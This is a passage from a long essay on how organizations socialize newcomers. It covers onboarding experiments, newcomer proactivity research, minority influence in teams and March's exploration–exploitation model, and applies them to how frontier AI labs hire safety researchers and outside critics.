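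In the individual-identity group, a senior manager talked for 15 minutes about how working at Wipro would let agents express themselves. The agents then ranked 15 objects by their usefulness to someone adrift on a life raft, compared their choices with those others might make, and wrote answers to questions such as "What three words best describe you as an individual?" Finally, they introduced their "best selves" to their future work group. Each agent received a badge and two sweatshirts with their own name on them.

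In the organizational-identity group, a senior manager and a star employee explained why Wipro was outstanding. Agents wrote down what made them proud to join, discussed their answers, and received a badge and sweatshirts with the company's name.

| Condition | Agents | Left by 30 May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual identity | 96 | 39 (41%) |
| Organizational identity | 101 | 52 (51%) |
| Control | 408 | 244 (60%) |

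The numbers of leavers are calculated from the percentage differences the researchers report. After adjusting for age, sex, experience, location and the customer account, they estimated that the rate of leaving at any given time was 1.9 times as high in the organizational-identity group as in the individual-identity group, and 2.2 times as high in the control group.

The comparison with the control group (41 against 60 per cent) is stronger than the comparison between the two identity groups (41 against 51 per cent). With this many agents, the first gap would rarely arise by chance, whereas by a simple test the second could do so about one time in eight. The second gap is statistically significant after adjustment, but that result depends on the model. The individual-identity group also had more previous work experience, and experienced agents were less likely to leave. The model adjusts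 for this, and the result held in the two customer accounts that all three groups served. The researchers assigned whole batches of agents, so each identity group consisted of perhaps five batches, and people who train together may also leave together. The evidence is therefore weaker than the total of 605 agents suggests.

Customer ratings were available for only 97 agents, all on a single account, and averaged 61 out of 100. Agents in the individual-identity group scored about 10 points higher than the control group, a statistically significant difference, and about 6 points higher than the organizational-identity group, which was not significant.

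A laboratory version with 175 American students had similar results. Of those who had the individual-identity introduction, 74 per cent came back to work a second day, against 55 per cent in the control condition and 54 per cent in the organizational one. This laboratory result now deserves little weight. In 2023 other researchers alleged that Gino, who led the laboratory study, had fabricated data in several unrelated studies, which she denies. Her co-authors set up Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected the data for each of their joint papers. Neither Cable nor Staats ever had the laboratory study's raw data. Gino did not collect the Wipro data, and Cable wrote in November 2023 that he and Staats still had them and had reproduced the results, although a confidentiality agreement prevents them from sharing the data.

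The experiment did not measure whether agents challenged their employer. Wipro wanted agents who stayed and pleased customers, and a call centre offers few occasions to contest the company's strategy. The session also encouraged agents to bring only their best selves to work. Cable and colleagues distinguish the best self from the true self, which includes less flattering qualities, and the last question agents answered was how they could repeat their best behaviour "on this job". An agent who found the accent training demeaning would have had no obvious place to say so.

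Kuang describes a more relevant study by Dufour and colleagues (2021), which followed 325 pairs of newcomers and supervisors. Newcomers whose supervisors supported their creativity performed better, were more satisfied and were better integrated. But a supervisor may welcome creative ideas about how to reach a target and still dislike questions about whether the target makes sense.

### Critics and academics at frontier labs

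Suppose a lab hires Hanna, a professor who has argued in print that AI companies release models too early. The lab can affirm at least three things about her, and each affects her independence differently.

The lab will almost certainly affirm a new safety researcher's skills, since it pays her for them. Affirming them requires no sacrifice from the lab and does not protect her judgment, because she can use the same skills to speed up releases.

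The norms of Hanna's profession are more awkward. Academics expect to publish results that embarrass their sponsors and to argue with colleagues in public. If the lab accepts these norms, Hanna keeps an audience that can tell her when she has become too lenient. If it treats every unpublished result as confidential, it strips away part of her identity as an academic, even if her new colleagues admire her papers.

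The lab may also affirm her critical stance by telling her it hired her to object. This protects her, but it can make her objections predictable. Colleagues who think of her as the person who always wants a delay can listen politely without changing their plans.

Outsiders seldom see what happens between the beginning and end of such appointments. In July 2023 Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and several colleagues published an automatic method for making chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, ignore their safeguards. OpenAI appointed him to its board in August 2024 and affirmed his skill at finding faults by presenting this research as one of his qualifications in its announcement. He kept his professorship, which gave him a professional standing that did not depend on OpenAI.

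Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, spent two years from 2022 on leave at OpenAI, where he worked on a way to mark text written by a model so that others could detect it. OpenAI valued his expertise but decided what to do with his results, and it had not released the method for its chatbot's text when he left. Because he had a job to return to, he had less to lose by disagreeing than a colleague whose career depended on the company.

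Labs find it harder to keep affirming a researcher's professional norms when the researcher publishes about the lab itself. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, was on OpenAI's board in October 2023 when she co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a paper that compared OpenAI's handling of releases unfavourably with that of its competitor Anthropic. The *New York Times* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the paper could harm the company, and that she defended it as academic work. She left the board the following month, as part of the settlement that brought Altman back after the board dismissed him. She and the company evidently disagreed about what a researcher could keep doing after becoming a director.

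Directors are a special case because their job is to supervise the company. A professor who joins a research team does not have that role, and she has to share an office with the people whose work she criticizes.

### Could a warm welcome soften a critic?

If Jones is right about support, the lab that treats Hanna best may also change her most. She will want to repay its kindness, and will find it harder to write that a project is reckless once she has eaten lunch with the people who run it. Cable, Gino and Staats suggest another route, arguing that people who feel they are acting authentically attribute their actions to themselves and so become more committed to them. A critic who feels free to be herself at a lab may therefore come to see its plans as partly her own, while a colleague who resents the lab keeps his distance from them.

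There is a good argument on the other side. Warnings are linked to psychological safety, and a newcomer takes less risk in speaking up if her colleagues like her. After a year, Hanna might also know more than she did as an outsider, and so raise fewer but better objections.

Both effects could occur at once, with more criticism in meetings and less in print. According to Schein's article in the MIT Sloan Management Review, a new member has to learn, among other things, not to criticize the organization in public. Anyone who judged Hanna by her articles would then think the lab had silenced her, and her manager might think she never stopped complaining.

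Comparing critics before and after they join a lab would be misleading, because labs notice critics when they are most outspoken, and people who score high on any imperfect measure tend to score closer to the average next time. Suppose scores on a questionnaire about concern over a lab's plans correlate .8 from one year to the next. Critics who scored two standard deviations above the average when hired would score about 1.6 above it a year later, even if the lab had no effect on them. A fair test would compare them with equally outspoken critics who stayed outside, ideally people who declined an offer from the same lab.

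Thomas's *Organisational Socialisation* used part of the design such a test would need. It surveyed British Army recruits five times and newcomers to a multinational professional services firm three times, and compared the recruits' expectations at the start and end of the study with those of serving soldiers. A study of critics could likewise track whether their views moved towards those of established staff. It should measure support separately from pressure to change one's values. If views moved most among people who had warm colleagues and felt no pressure, that would suggest the welcome itself caused the change.

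Critics who move towards their colleagues' views may still have done so because of better evidence. One way to check is to ask critics, before they join and again a year later, to forecast specific events, such as whether a new model will pass a named safety test or cause a particular kind of accident. If their forecasts become more accurate than those of comparable outsiders, they have probably learned something. If they become more optimistic but no more accurate, the welcome they received more likely explains the change. Their opinions after leaving would help too. A critic who resumes her old criticism as soon as she resigns was probably holding it back, while one who stays mild has either changed her mind or is still influenced by friendships, shares or a confidentiality agreement.

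A lab could also adapt the Wipro experiment. Some new researchers would spend an hour on their first day introducing their strengths to the team. Others would spend it explaining what they think the lab is getting wrong, with a senior manager there to answer. A year later, outside interviewers would ask both groups which of the lab's plans they disagreed with and whom they had told. The second version affirms newcomers' critical views as well as their skills, and the comparison would show whether that makes a lasting difference.

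## Newcomers who seek information, feedback and allies

Employers only partly control how newcomers settle in. Hanna, the professor who criticized AI companies in print before a lab hired her, can wait for her colleagues to explain the lab or find out for herself. She can ask to see old test results, have lunch with people from other teams, and tell her manager in the second month that she would rather work on release decisions than on test design. Researchers use the term newcomer proactivity for the steps newcomers take on their own initiative to learn about a job, settle into it or change it.

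Many studies use some version of Susan Ashford and Stewart Black's list of proactive behaviors from *Proactivity during organizational entry* (1996). The table lists the seven behaviors and the correlations that Bauer and colleagues (2025) found between each one and four signs of adjustment: acceptance by colleagues, role clarity, task mastery and a feeling of fit.

| Behaviour | What Hanna might do | Correlation with adjustment |
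|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Ask how the lab decides that a model is ready | .19 to .25 |
| Feedback seeking | Ask whether her first report was any good | .21 to .32, but none with fit |
| General socializing | Go to the Friday drinks | .24 to .38 |
| Building relationships | Get to know her manager | .20 to .31 |
| Networking | Get to know people in other departments | .16 to .26 |
| Positive framing | Treat a cancelled project as a chance to learn something else | .39 to .49 (fit not tested) |
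| Job change negotiation | Ask to work on release decisions instead | .18 with acceptance, none with clarity or mastery (fit not tested) |

Of the seven, only job change negotiation is meant to change the role. Positive framing changes only the newcomer, who comes to see the same facts in a better light. Nicholson would call negotiation role development and positive framing personal development. The other five can help change either the role or the newcomer. If Hanna asks how to fill in a test report, the answer helps her fit in, but if she asks who can overrule the report, the answer may help her change what reports are for. A friend in another department can explain the local customs or support her objection to them.

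### Does structure discourage newcomers from asking?

Jones's reasoning about uncertainty suggests that newcomers with structured onboarding would ask little, because the programme has already answered their questions. Newcomers without that structure would have to be proactive and find the information themselves.

Jamie Gruman, Alan Saks and David Zweig (2006), in *Organizational socialization tactics and newcomer proactive behaviors*, set this hypothesis against a rival one, that structure encourages newcomers to be proactive. A structured programme gives newcomers much of what they need to ask questions, such as peers to exchange information with, a known series of steps to ask about, and experienced colleagues who expect questions. Newcomers without these may not know whom to ask or what to ask about.

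In a survey of 140 university students at the end of co-op placements, which are periods of work that form part of a degree, those who reported more structured tactics also reported more proactive behaviour. This fits the hypothesis that structure encourages such behaviour, but the survey alone is weak evidence because the same students described both their onboarding and their own behaviour.

Pooled data show the same pattern. *Supplemental Material 1. Example Code of Meta-Analyses Syntax in R*, the supplement to a meta-analysis of 82 papers, gives average correlations between structured tactics and proactive behaviour of .39 for people in their first jobs and .29 for people with work experience, after correcting for measurement error. The intervals overlap (.22 to .56 and .23 to .35), so the difference may be due to chance. Many of these samples have the same weakness as the co-op survey,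 but it is now hard to argue that structure makes newcomers passive.

One sample in the supplement, 186 newcomers from a 1999 study by Weatherly, suggests a possible reason. Information seeking correlated .24 with serial tactics and only .02 with investiture. Newcomers in that sample asked more when they had a veteran to ask, but hardly more when they were warmly welcomed.

This result seems at odds with Jones's. Newcomers with structured onboarding are more active, yet Ashforth and Saks found that graduates with such onboarding made fewer attempts to change their role. Both findings can hold if the proactivity questionnaires mostly measure effort to fit in, and most of the behaviors listed above are efforts to fit in. So a manager who sees recruits asking questions all day learns very little about whether they will propose doing the job differently.

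### What proactive newcomers gain

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of newcomer proactive behaviours on socialization outcomes*, combined 45 samples totalling 11,508 newcomers. They grouped the behaviours into four, with information and feedback seeking combined as "sensemaking". They then used relative weight analysis, which divides the predictable variation in an outcome among overlapping predictors. Positive framing was the strongest predictor of five of the seven outcomes. Relationship building was the strongest predictor of social integration, and job change negotiation was the weakest predictor overall.

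The seven outcomes were role clarity, task mastery, social integration, performance, satisfaction, commitment and the intention to quit. None of them measures whether the job changed, and the 2025 meta-analysis also leaves out role orientation. Job change negotiation ranked last on measures of fitting in, which is not what people negotiate for. If Zhao and colleagues had been able to measure whether newcomers ended up with a different job, the order might well have been reversed.

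The apparent effect of positive framing should also be discounted somewhat, because a cheerful temperament could produce both the framing and the good results. Even if positive framing does help, the way it helps should worry anyone who relies on newcomers to notice problems. A software tester who sees a serious fault go out to customers can tell herself that this is a useful lesson in how the business works, which will probably make her happier but won't fix the fault.

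Proactive newcomers seem to learn more. Ashforth, Sluss and Saks (2007), in *Socialization Tactics, Proactive Behavior, and Newcomer Learning*, followed 150 business and engineering graduates through their first seven months and found that structured onboarding and proactive behaviour were each associated with how much the graduates had learned. *Sculptures or Sculptors?*, a meta-analysis of 77 studies, reports that organizations' tactics affect how newcomers turn out more than newcomers' own proactivity does, although the relative effect of proactivity is larger in recent studies.

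### Asking and absorbing

Newcomers who ask questions mostly learn what insiders already think. Suppose that Sam, the recruit whom Petra trained to test models, brings her every alarming answer a model gives instead of waiting for her to comment. In his first month he hears a dozen times that the question was badly worded, which a shyer recruit might take a year to hear as often. His uncertainty falls quickly and his role becomes clear. He is adjusting well on every measure in the meta-analyses, and he has adopted Petra's view of alarming answers sooner than he would have by sitting quietly.

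Feedback seeking goes further than information seeking in this respect. When Sam asks Petra whether his report is good, he is asking her to judge it by her standard, and he will presumably write the next one to meet that standard.

But a recruit who asks nothing gains little useful independence, because he is uninformed and insiders can easily dismiss his objections. Asking questions can also reveal that an explanation doesn't hold up. If Sam asks Petra for the cases behind her rule and she can remember only three, both learn that the rule may rest on little evidence. Bauer and colleagues quote Arnon Reichers's earlier idea that newcomers and insiders "proact on each other", which allows each to influence the other, but they note that their own analysis does not examine those exchanges.

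So one has to look at what newcomers ask and whom they ask, because counting their questions is not enough. Suppose two more recruits, Nadia and Omar, each ask twenty questions in a month. Nadia asks Petra all of hers, about the right way to run a test. Omar divides his among Petra, a sales manager and a researcher who has left the lab, and asks them why the last model came out when it did. A scale that counts how often newcomers seek information would give Nadia and Omar the same score, even though she has heard one view of her job and he has heard three views of the lab's decision, which may not agree.

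Omar's questions are probably riskier. Yin, Liden and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Newcomer Proactive Behaviors Received by Leaders and Peers?*, point out that colleagues do not always view newcomers' proactive behaviour positively, and that newcomers can suffer as a result. If colleagues undermine a newcomer, the damage may be considerable. In the 2025 meta-analysis, undermining correlated with acceptance, role clarity and task mastery at −.39 to −.50, though these figures come from few studies. A recruit who notices disapproval may ask just as many questions but switch to Nadia's kind, which would leave his proactivity score unchanged.

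Experienced recruits may ask less because they are confident or feel they should already know the answers. *Newcomers Flying Solo* (2026) uses feedback-seeking theory to dispute the assumption that newcomers who see themselves as experienced always adjust better. Adjusting more slowly might help someone like Hanna keep her own opinions, but it could also prolong any mistaken beliefs she has about the lab.

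### When teams take up a newcomer's idea

A newcomer who has kept an independent view still has to get somebody to act on it. Hoon-Seok Choi and John Levine (2004) studied this in *Minority influence in work teams*, using teams of a commander and two subordinates who monitored planes in a simulated air-surveillance task. The experimenters let some teams choose their strategy and assigned one to the others. After a work shift, they told each team that it had succeeded or failed. They then replaced one subordinate with a newcomer who was secretly working with them and who suggested a different strategy for the next shift.

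The newcomer had more influence in teams that had failed and in teams that had not chosen their strategy. Both results are intuitive, since failure gives people a reason to change, and people feel less need to defend a decision that somebody else made. By analogy, a newcomer would have the least influence on the leaders of a fast-growing company who picked its strategy themselves. Lower-level employees who inherited the strategy should listen more readily, but unlike Choi and Levine's teams, they can't change it.

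How the newcomer talks also matters. In *When and how groups utilize dissenting newcomer knowledge* (Kane and Rink, 2016), 61 groups of three students folded paper sailboats on a production line. After three rounds, a confederate replaced one member and proposed a better routine with fewer folds. She said either that "we" should use it or that "you" should, and the group believed either that she would stay or that she would leave before the last round. The counts here are calculated from the published percentages.

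| Groups that adopted the newcomer's routine | Newcomer said "we" | Newcomer said "I" and "you" |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent newcomer | 11 of 16 (69%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Temporary newcomer | 10 of 15 (67%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |

Kane and Rink conclude that groups judge a permanent newcomer socially, as someone they will have to keep working with, and a temporary one by the usefulness of her idea. The sailboat experiment doesn't establish this. The wording made a difference of 38 percentage points for permanent newcomers and 17 for temporary ones, but with so few groups, a gap that large between the two differences would arise by chance about four times in ten. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment in which 118 students read about a newcomer to an imaginary project team. Students who were more accepting of the newcomer were also more willing to use the idea, but only if the newcomer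 was staying. However, the acceptance questions included whether the newcomer would soon "become a full part of the team", which doesn't make sense for someone who is about to leave.

The sailboat study does show how easily a team can pass up an improvement. Of the 61 groups, 28 kept the old routine, although nobody's career depended on it and the new one was plainly shorter. Kane and Rink cite a review of 50 years of research, which both co-authored. It found that groups use newcomers' knowledge fairly rarely, but do so more often when they have been performing badly, when they care little about the task, or when the merit of the idea is easy to see.

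Saying "we" has a drawback for someone with Hanna's background. *How Newcomers Can Influence Established Groups* describes research by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues in which established members reacted badly to newcomers' criticism, but less so if the newcomer had rejected a group she used to belong to. Hanna's criticisms might therefore carry more weight at the lab if she disparaged academics, but she would be giving up the allegiance that made her criticisms worth having.

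The newcomers in Kane and Rink's and Choi and Levine's experiments followed scripts, so nobody could talk them out of their ideas. Sydney Phlegar, Kareena del Rosario, Oana Dumitru and Tessa West published an experiment with unscripted newcomers in June 2026, which Silicon Canals has described in detail. Two strangers chatted online for five minutes before a third joined them to choose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. Everyone had notes that made the best applicant look like the worst, and one person also had the information that corrected this. When that person was one of the original pair, 28.7 per cent of teams chose the best applicant, compared with 15 per cent when it was the newcomer. Telling teams that the informed member had scored well on a personality-judgment test did not reliably help.

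The researchers did not preregister their predictions, and ten minutes of typing among strangers is very different from a job. Still, the study included 370 teams, and its insiders differed from newcomers only in having known each other for five minutes.

Hayashi (2023), in *Newcomers and the Innovative Group Process*, seems to contradict this. In two experiments, 231 psychology students worked with computer-controlled partners, and a partner with a new perspective shifted the majority more if it joined late than if it was there from the start. Perhaps the results differ because people can try out a new perspective for themselves, whereas the pilot teams had to take a stranger's word for facts they had not seen. If so, a safety researcher who can demonstrate a fault to her colleagues should persuade them much more easily than one who reports a worry.

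Newcomers can also make a group more creative without winning any argument. *Old wine in a new bottle* (Choi and Thompson, 2005) reports two experiments comparing groups whose membership changed between tasks with groups that stayed the same. The changing groups produced more ideas and more kinds of idea, and the arrival of a productive newcomer made the old members more creative. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary of a 2025 study by Montani, Dufour and Andiappan, trusting their coworkers makes newcomers themselves more innovative, most of all in teams that argue a lot about the work but have little personal friction.

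All these proposals concerned how to do a task or which answer to give, and no confederate suggested that the group stop making sailboats. A newcomer who wanted to suggest that would presumably need even more acceptance first, and outside an experiment she would have to earn it over months of asking colleagues how things are done. *Minority Influence in Organizations* notes that newcomers quickly adapt to a group's norms and side with its majority, so by the time her colleagues are ready to listen, she may no longer want to suggest it.

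## How fast newcomers should conform: March's model

If a newcomer adopts her colleagues' view before they are ready to listen to her, they lose the chance to learn from her. James March, an organization theorist at Stanford, simulated this problem on a computer in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He distinguished exploitation (using and refining what an organization already knows) from exploration (trying out what it does not know), and argued that organizations tend to neglect exploration because its returns are slower and less certain. Socialization can make this worse, because the faster newcomers learn the established view, the sooner the organization runs out of people who might know something different.

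### The rules of the model

The model consists of a reality, a group of people, and an organizational code, which stands for the beliefs built into an organization's rules, procedures and customs. Reality is a list of *m* facts, each with the value 1 (yes) or −1 (no). Each person and the code hold a belief about every fact, with the value 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). A program that simulates the model needs four steps.

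1. Set each fact to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Set each belief of each of the *n* people to 1, 0 or −1 with equal probability. Set the code to 0 on every fact.
2. In each round, compare each person with the code, fact by fact. Where the code is 0, the person's belief stays as it is. Where the code has an opinion that differs from the person's, the person adopts it with probability *p*₁.
3. In the same round, find everyone whose beliefs match reality on more facts than the code does. March calls these people the superior group. Where the code agrees with the group's majority view on a fact, leave it alone. Where it differs, let *k* be the number of group members who differ from the code on that fact minus the number who agree with it. The code stays the same with probability (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ and otherwise changes to the majority view.
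4. Repeat until nothing changes.

*p*₁ is the speed at which people conform, and *p*₂ is the speed at which the organization learns from its best-informed members. March used 30 facts and 50 people and averaged 80 runs for each setting. His main measure was the share of facts on which the code was right.

March does not explain how to count members of the superior group who have no opinion. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018) rebuilt the model from his description in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* and ignored these members. March specifies that the code responds to beliefs at the start of the round, and the simplest assumption is that people likewise respond to the code as it stood then.

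Nobody in the model ever observes reality or persuades a colleague directly. One person's knowledge can reach another only by changing the code.

### A single dissenter

Suppose a lab's code includes the false belief that tests reliably predict how a new model will behave in ordinary use. Moira, the tester who writes to the leadership opposing the next model, arrives with the correct belief and keeps it in each round with probability 1 − *p*₁. If *p*₁ is .1, the chance that she still dissents after ten rounds is .9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and on average she conforms in the tenth round. If *p*₁ is .5, the chance is .5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, and on average she conforms in the second round.

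Whether the code learns from Moira depends first on what else she knows. If the code is right on 18 of the 30 facts and she is right on only 17, she is outside the superior group, and her correct belief about tests has no effect. If she is right on 20, she belongs to the group, and the result also depends on the other members. If five members dissent from the code on this fact and two agree with it, *k* is 3, and with *p*₂ at .5 the chance that the code changes in that round is 1 − .5³, or 87.5 per cent. If Moira dissents and the only two other members agree with the code, the majority already holds the code's view, so the code cannot change, and she has no way to persuade the other two.

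The simplest case is the one in which Moira is the only member of the superior group and remains so, which makes *k* equal to 1. In each round the code adopts her belief with probability *p*₂. With probability *q* = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), neither she nor the code changes, and they start the next round where they were. Otherwise she conforms and the organization has lost its chance. The probability that the code learns from her in time is therefore

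*p*₂(1 + *q* + *q*² + …) = *p*₂ / (1 − *q*).

| Speed at which Moira conforms (*p*₁) | Still dissents after ten rounds if the code never changes | Code learns in time, *p*₂ = .1 | Code learns in time, *p*₂ = .5 | Code learns in time, *p*₂ = .9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | 35% | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| .5 | 0.1% | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| .9 | Practically 0 | 11% | 53% | 91% |

Moira's stubbornness matters most when the organization learns slowly. An organization that learns quickly gets her knowledge even if she conforms almost immediately, as long as someone asks her in the first round.

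Slow socialization is as likely to preserve a newcomer's mistakes as their correct beliefs. When *p*₁ is .1, a newcomer who is wrong where the code is right also has a 35 per cent chance of still being wrong after ten rounds.

### Slow and fast learners

In March's basic simulations nobody leaves and reality stays fixed. The people and the code always end up with identical beliefs, some of them false, and nothing changes after that. This happens sooner when learning rates are higher.

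Slower conformity led to a better-informed code in the end, and the best results by far came when the code adapted quickly and people conformed slowly. When people conformed quickly, however, a slower code did better. The single-dissenter calculation cannot show this because it covers only a fact on which the superior group is right, and the code also copies the group's errors. Presumably a quick code picks up many of these errors early, and quick conformers adopt them before anyone can correct them.

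The code ends up with far more correct beliefs than anyone had at the start. Each person begins with about 10 correct beliefs out of 30, and the best-informed of the 50 typically has about 16. In Chanda and colleagues' version, the final code was right on at least 70 per cent of facts, or 21 out of 30. In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, an extension of the model, Rodan (2005) argues that without experiments an organization cannot learn more than its best-informed founding member knew. That would be true if everyone copied one person, but in March's model the code combines the correct beliefs of many people.

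March then mixed fast learners (*p*₁ = .9) with slow ones (*p*₁ = .1), keeping *p*₂ at .5. At any given average speed, the mixed organization ended up with more knowledge than one where everyone learned at that speed. Chanda and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 runs per setting. The code was right on over 80 per cent of facts when seven-eighths of the people were slow learners, and on about 70 per cent when seven-eighths were fast.

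In March's model, fast learners knew more than slow learners after 20 rounds, and they knew even more if they had slow colleagues. Slow learners gained nothing from having fast colleagues. March points out that nobody has an obvious reason to learn slowly while others learn fast, so an organization that lets people choose will probably have too few slow learners. In a lab, a researcher who holds on to her doubts for an extra year may improve her colleagues' understanding while knowing less than they do.

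### Turnover and a changing reality

An organization whose members conform quickly can get new opinions by replacing people. March let each person leave with probability *p*₃ in each round and gave the replacement random beliefs. Moderate turnover improved the code's knowledge after 20 rounds when people conformed quickly, but turnover only reduced it when they conformed slowly, because people left before they had learned much.

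The recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. They helped because some of what they knew was not yet in the code, while the veterans' knowledge already was. March quotes the chemist Michael Polanyi, who believed he would never have conceived one of his theories if he had known the field better. Polanyi did not know the strong but false objections that would have made him drop the idea.

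This benefit depends on hiring people regardless of their beliefs. March notes that turnover would be much less useful if an organization chose recruits closer to the code. The LINC supervisor who could recognize a LINC person on an airplane would have gained little from turnover, however many people he hired.

Turnover matters more when reality changes. In other runs, each fact had a 2 per cent chance of reversing in every round, with *p*₁ and *p*₂ both at .5. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose to a moderate level and then fell to the level of guessing, because once everyone agreed, nobody noticed the changes. With turnover (*p*₃) at .1, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level for the roughly 100 rounds March plotted.

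Once beliefs have stopped changing, their advantage over guessing shrinks by 4 per cent a round, because each reversal makes a right belief wrong or a wrong belief right. Half of the advantage is gone after 17 rounds, so a code that was right on 80 per cent of facts would then be right on 65 per cent. This is a serious problem for an AI lab, where a test that detected dangerous abilities in one generation of models may miss them in the next.

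Turnover also creates a conflict of interest. Veterans benefit from other people's departures as long as they keep their own jobs, so March expects them to seek permanent positions for themselves and oppose them for everyone else.

### When slow conformity fails

The advantage of slow conformity depends on what people believe when they arrive. People in March's model start out right on a third of the facts, wrong on a third and with no opinion on the rest. Chanda and colleagues changed 15 per cent of each person's beliefs to wrong ones, which left people right on about 28 per cent and wrong on 43 per cent. This reversed the result. The code ended up right on about 35 per cent of facts when most people conformed quickly, and on 17 per cent when most conformed slowly. The two strategies did equally well when the researchers changed about 10 per cent of beliefs.

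The reversal happens because the code's first beliefs come from the majority, which is usually wrong with these starting beliefs. After two rounds the code was wrong on 84 per cent of facts and right on 7 per cent, so people with very poor knowledge could still outscore it and join the superior group. Slow conformity then gave members more time to replace their remaining correct beliefs with the code's wrong ones. But even quick conformity gave a worse result than tossing a coin on every fact, so the organization would have done better to hire different people.

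Slow conformity therefore helps a lab only if its new safety researchers do not all hold the same misconception, such as a mistaken theory of how AI systems fail.

Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models Revisiting March's exploration–exploitation study*, found disparities between March's published description and the program that generated his results. Chanda and colleagues, who also obtained the program, left out its undocumented steps because these conflicted with March's theory. Their results showed the same pattern as his with slightly different figures, so anyone who programs the four steps should expect to reproduce his conclusions but not his exact numbers.

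### Groups joined by a few links

In March's model everyone learns from one central code, but in most organizations people learn mainly from those they work with. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, removed the code and placed people in groups of seven. On each of 100 facts, each person adopts the majority view of her higher-scoring contacts with probability .3. *Organization Science* published a later version as *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010).

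Scoring is stricter than in March's model. The facts come in blocks of five, and a block earns five points if all five beliefs about it are right and nothing otherwise. People can therefore see that a colleague is doing better without knowing which of her beliefs explain it.

The researchers then replaced a share, β, of the links within groups with links to random people elsewhere, and averaged 100 runs for each value of β. Performance was highest when β was about .1 and declined steadily as β rose to 1, when the groups no longer existed. When everyone could learn from everyone else, the average score was 36.7 out of 100, because people copied the early leaders and differences of opinion disappeared.

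Too few links were also harmful. With β at 0, only the fixed links between groups remained, learning was slow and the final result was poor. In completely isolated groups the average score was close to zero, because only blocks that are entirely right score. A person has a 1 in 243 chance of starting with any given block entirely right, and a group of seven has 140 blocks between them. In about 56 per cent of groups, nobody starts with a complete block, so everyone scores zero and there is nobody to learn from.

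The groups thus preserve different opinions long enough to improve them, and the few outside links spread the results. A separate safety team might work this way if it had some regular contact with the people who build models. But everyone in the simulation works on the same list of facts, with no specialists, while a safety team has to persuade people whose main task is different from its own.

### How an organization recognizes who is right

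All of March's results depend on the code learning only from people who know more than it does. According to Chanda and colleagues, if the code learned from all members equally, how fast people conformed would not affect its knowledge. Slow conformity helps only because the organization can tell who is right, and the simulation makes this easy by comparing everyone's beliefs with reality.

Real organizations have to use a substitute for knowing who is well informed, and many use seniority. Rodan concludes from his simulations that they should use performance instead, and give recent performance more weight than a long record, particularly when conditions change rapidly. He also recommends strict entry requirements. Performance is harder to judge on a safety team, whose best result may be an accident that did not happen. If managers judge who is well informed by who agrees with them, the superior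 group will agree with the code and the code will never change, however many dissenters the organization keeps.

Rodan also argues that organizations often allow experiments only on questions they have not settled. Everyone then tests the same few things and leaves the settled beliefs untested. Moira's lab might welcome new ideas about test design while treating the decision to train the next model as closed.

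March's model leaves out pay, power and conflicting goals. In it, nobody loses by dissenting or profits from a false belief, whereas a real manager's bonus may depend on a release. Moira's objection to the next AI model is also only partly about facts. Whether tests predict behaviour has a right answer, but how much risk is acceptable does not, so mutual learning could not settle it.

It is also unclear how quickly newcomers at any real organization conform in March's sense. His model doesn't specify how long a round lasts, and nobody has measured *p*₁ for a frontier lab. Jones's structured tactics presumably raise *p*₁, but his questionnaire covered changes to the job, not beliefs.

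Finally, variety has a drawback, which March describes in a second model in the same article. Each organization's performance is a random draw, and the highest draw wins. Only the average matters against a single rival, but when there are many rivals, an organization with a slightly lower average and more variable results may be more likely to win. For an organization trying not to come last, variability is a disadvantage. Companies racing to build the best AI model are trying to come first, while their safety teams exist mainly to prevent the worst outcomes, which is closer to trying not to come last. A safety team therefore needs newcomers whose dissent catches more errors than it introduces, and a low *p*₁ does not guarantee that.

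## How frontier labs bring in safety researchers

Nobody has measured how fast newcomers conform at a frontier lab, but the labs publish a good deal about how they recruit. Safety researchers can apply directly to a team, or first spend some months in a residency inside a lab, a fellowship that a lab runs mostly outside its offices, or an independent training programme.

### Applying directly to a team

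Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team works on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). The team was hiring for several posts in summer 2026. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, write that they are not looking for a particular "type" of person. They call everyone a "member of technical staff", although some recruits will do more engineering and others more research. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists a salary of $174,000 to $253,000 a year, plus equity.

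OpenAI's advert *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations* is for someone to measure and reduce harmful actions by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Applicants need no experience in safety, and OpenAI welcomes people who have only recently decided that the subject matters. It asks for "comfort with ambiguity", so recruits probably have to work out part of the job themselves. They spend three days a week in the office. In early 2026, Anthropic required staff to spend only a quarter of their time in the office, with more for some roles. A new researcher who came in so rarely would learn less by watching colleagues.

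OpenAI trains some direct hires as a group. The recruits in its *Research Scientist / Research Engineer, Early Career Cohort* were due to start together in June 2026. Most were students and recent graduates who had done well in mathematics or programming competitions. They would spend a month in a research "bootcamp", meet several teams, and then join one through a matching process. The cohort is for research generally rather than safety, but it shows that a frontier lab can use collective and formal tactics.

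### Residencies and student placements

The OpenAI residency takes researchers and engineers from other fields, such as physics and neuroscience. When it began in 2022, OpenAI dropped the curriculum of an earlier programme and put residents to work on its teams' current projects. In an information session that OpenAI (2025) published, Jackie Hehir, who runs the residency, said that each resident joins one research team, which may or may not work on safety, and gets a mentor. Resident and mentor work closely for the first 60 to 90 days. Hehir contrasted this with how OpenAI treats staff who arrive from another research organization or with a doctorate in AI. After a starter project, the resident takes on one that matters to the team, with presentations at the midpoint and end.

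OpenAI's residents used to start in cohorts. The company stopped doing this because its teams' needs changed too quickly, and residents now start at different times, with 10 to 20 there at any time.

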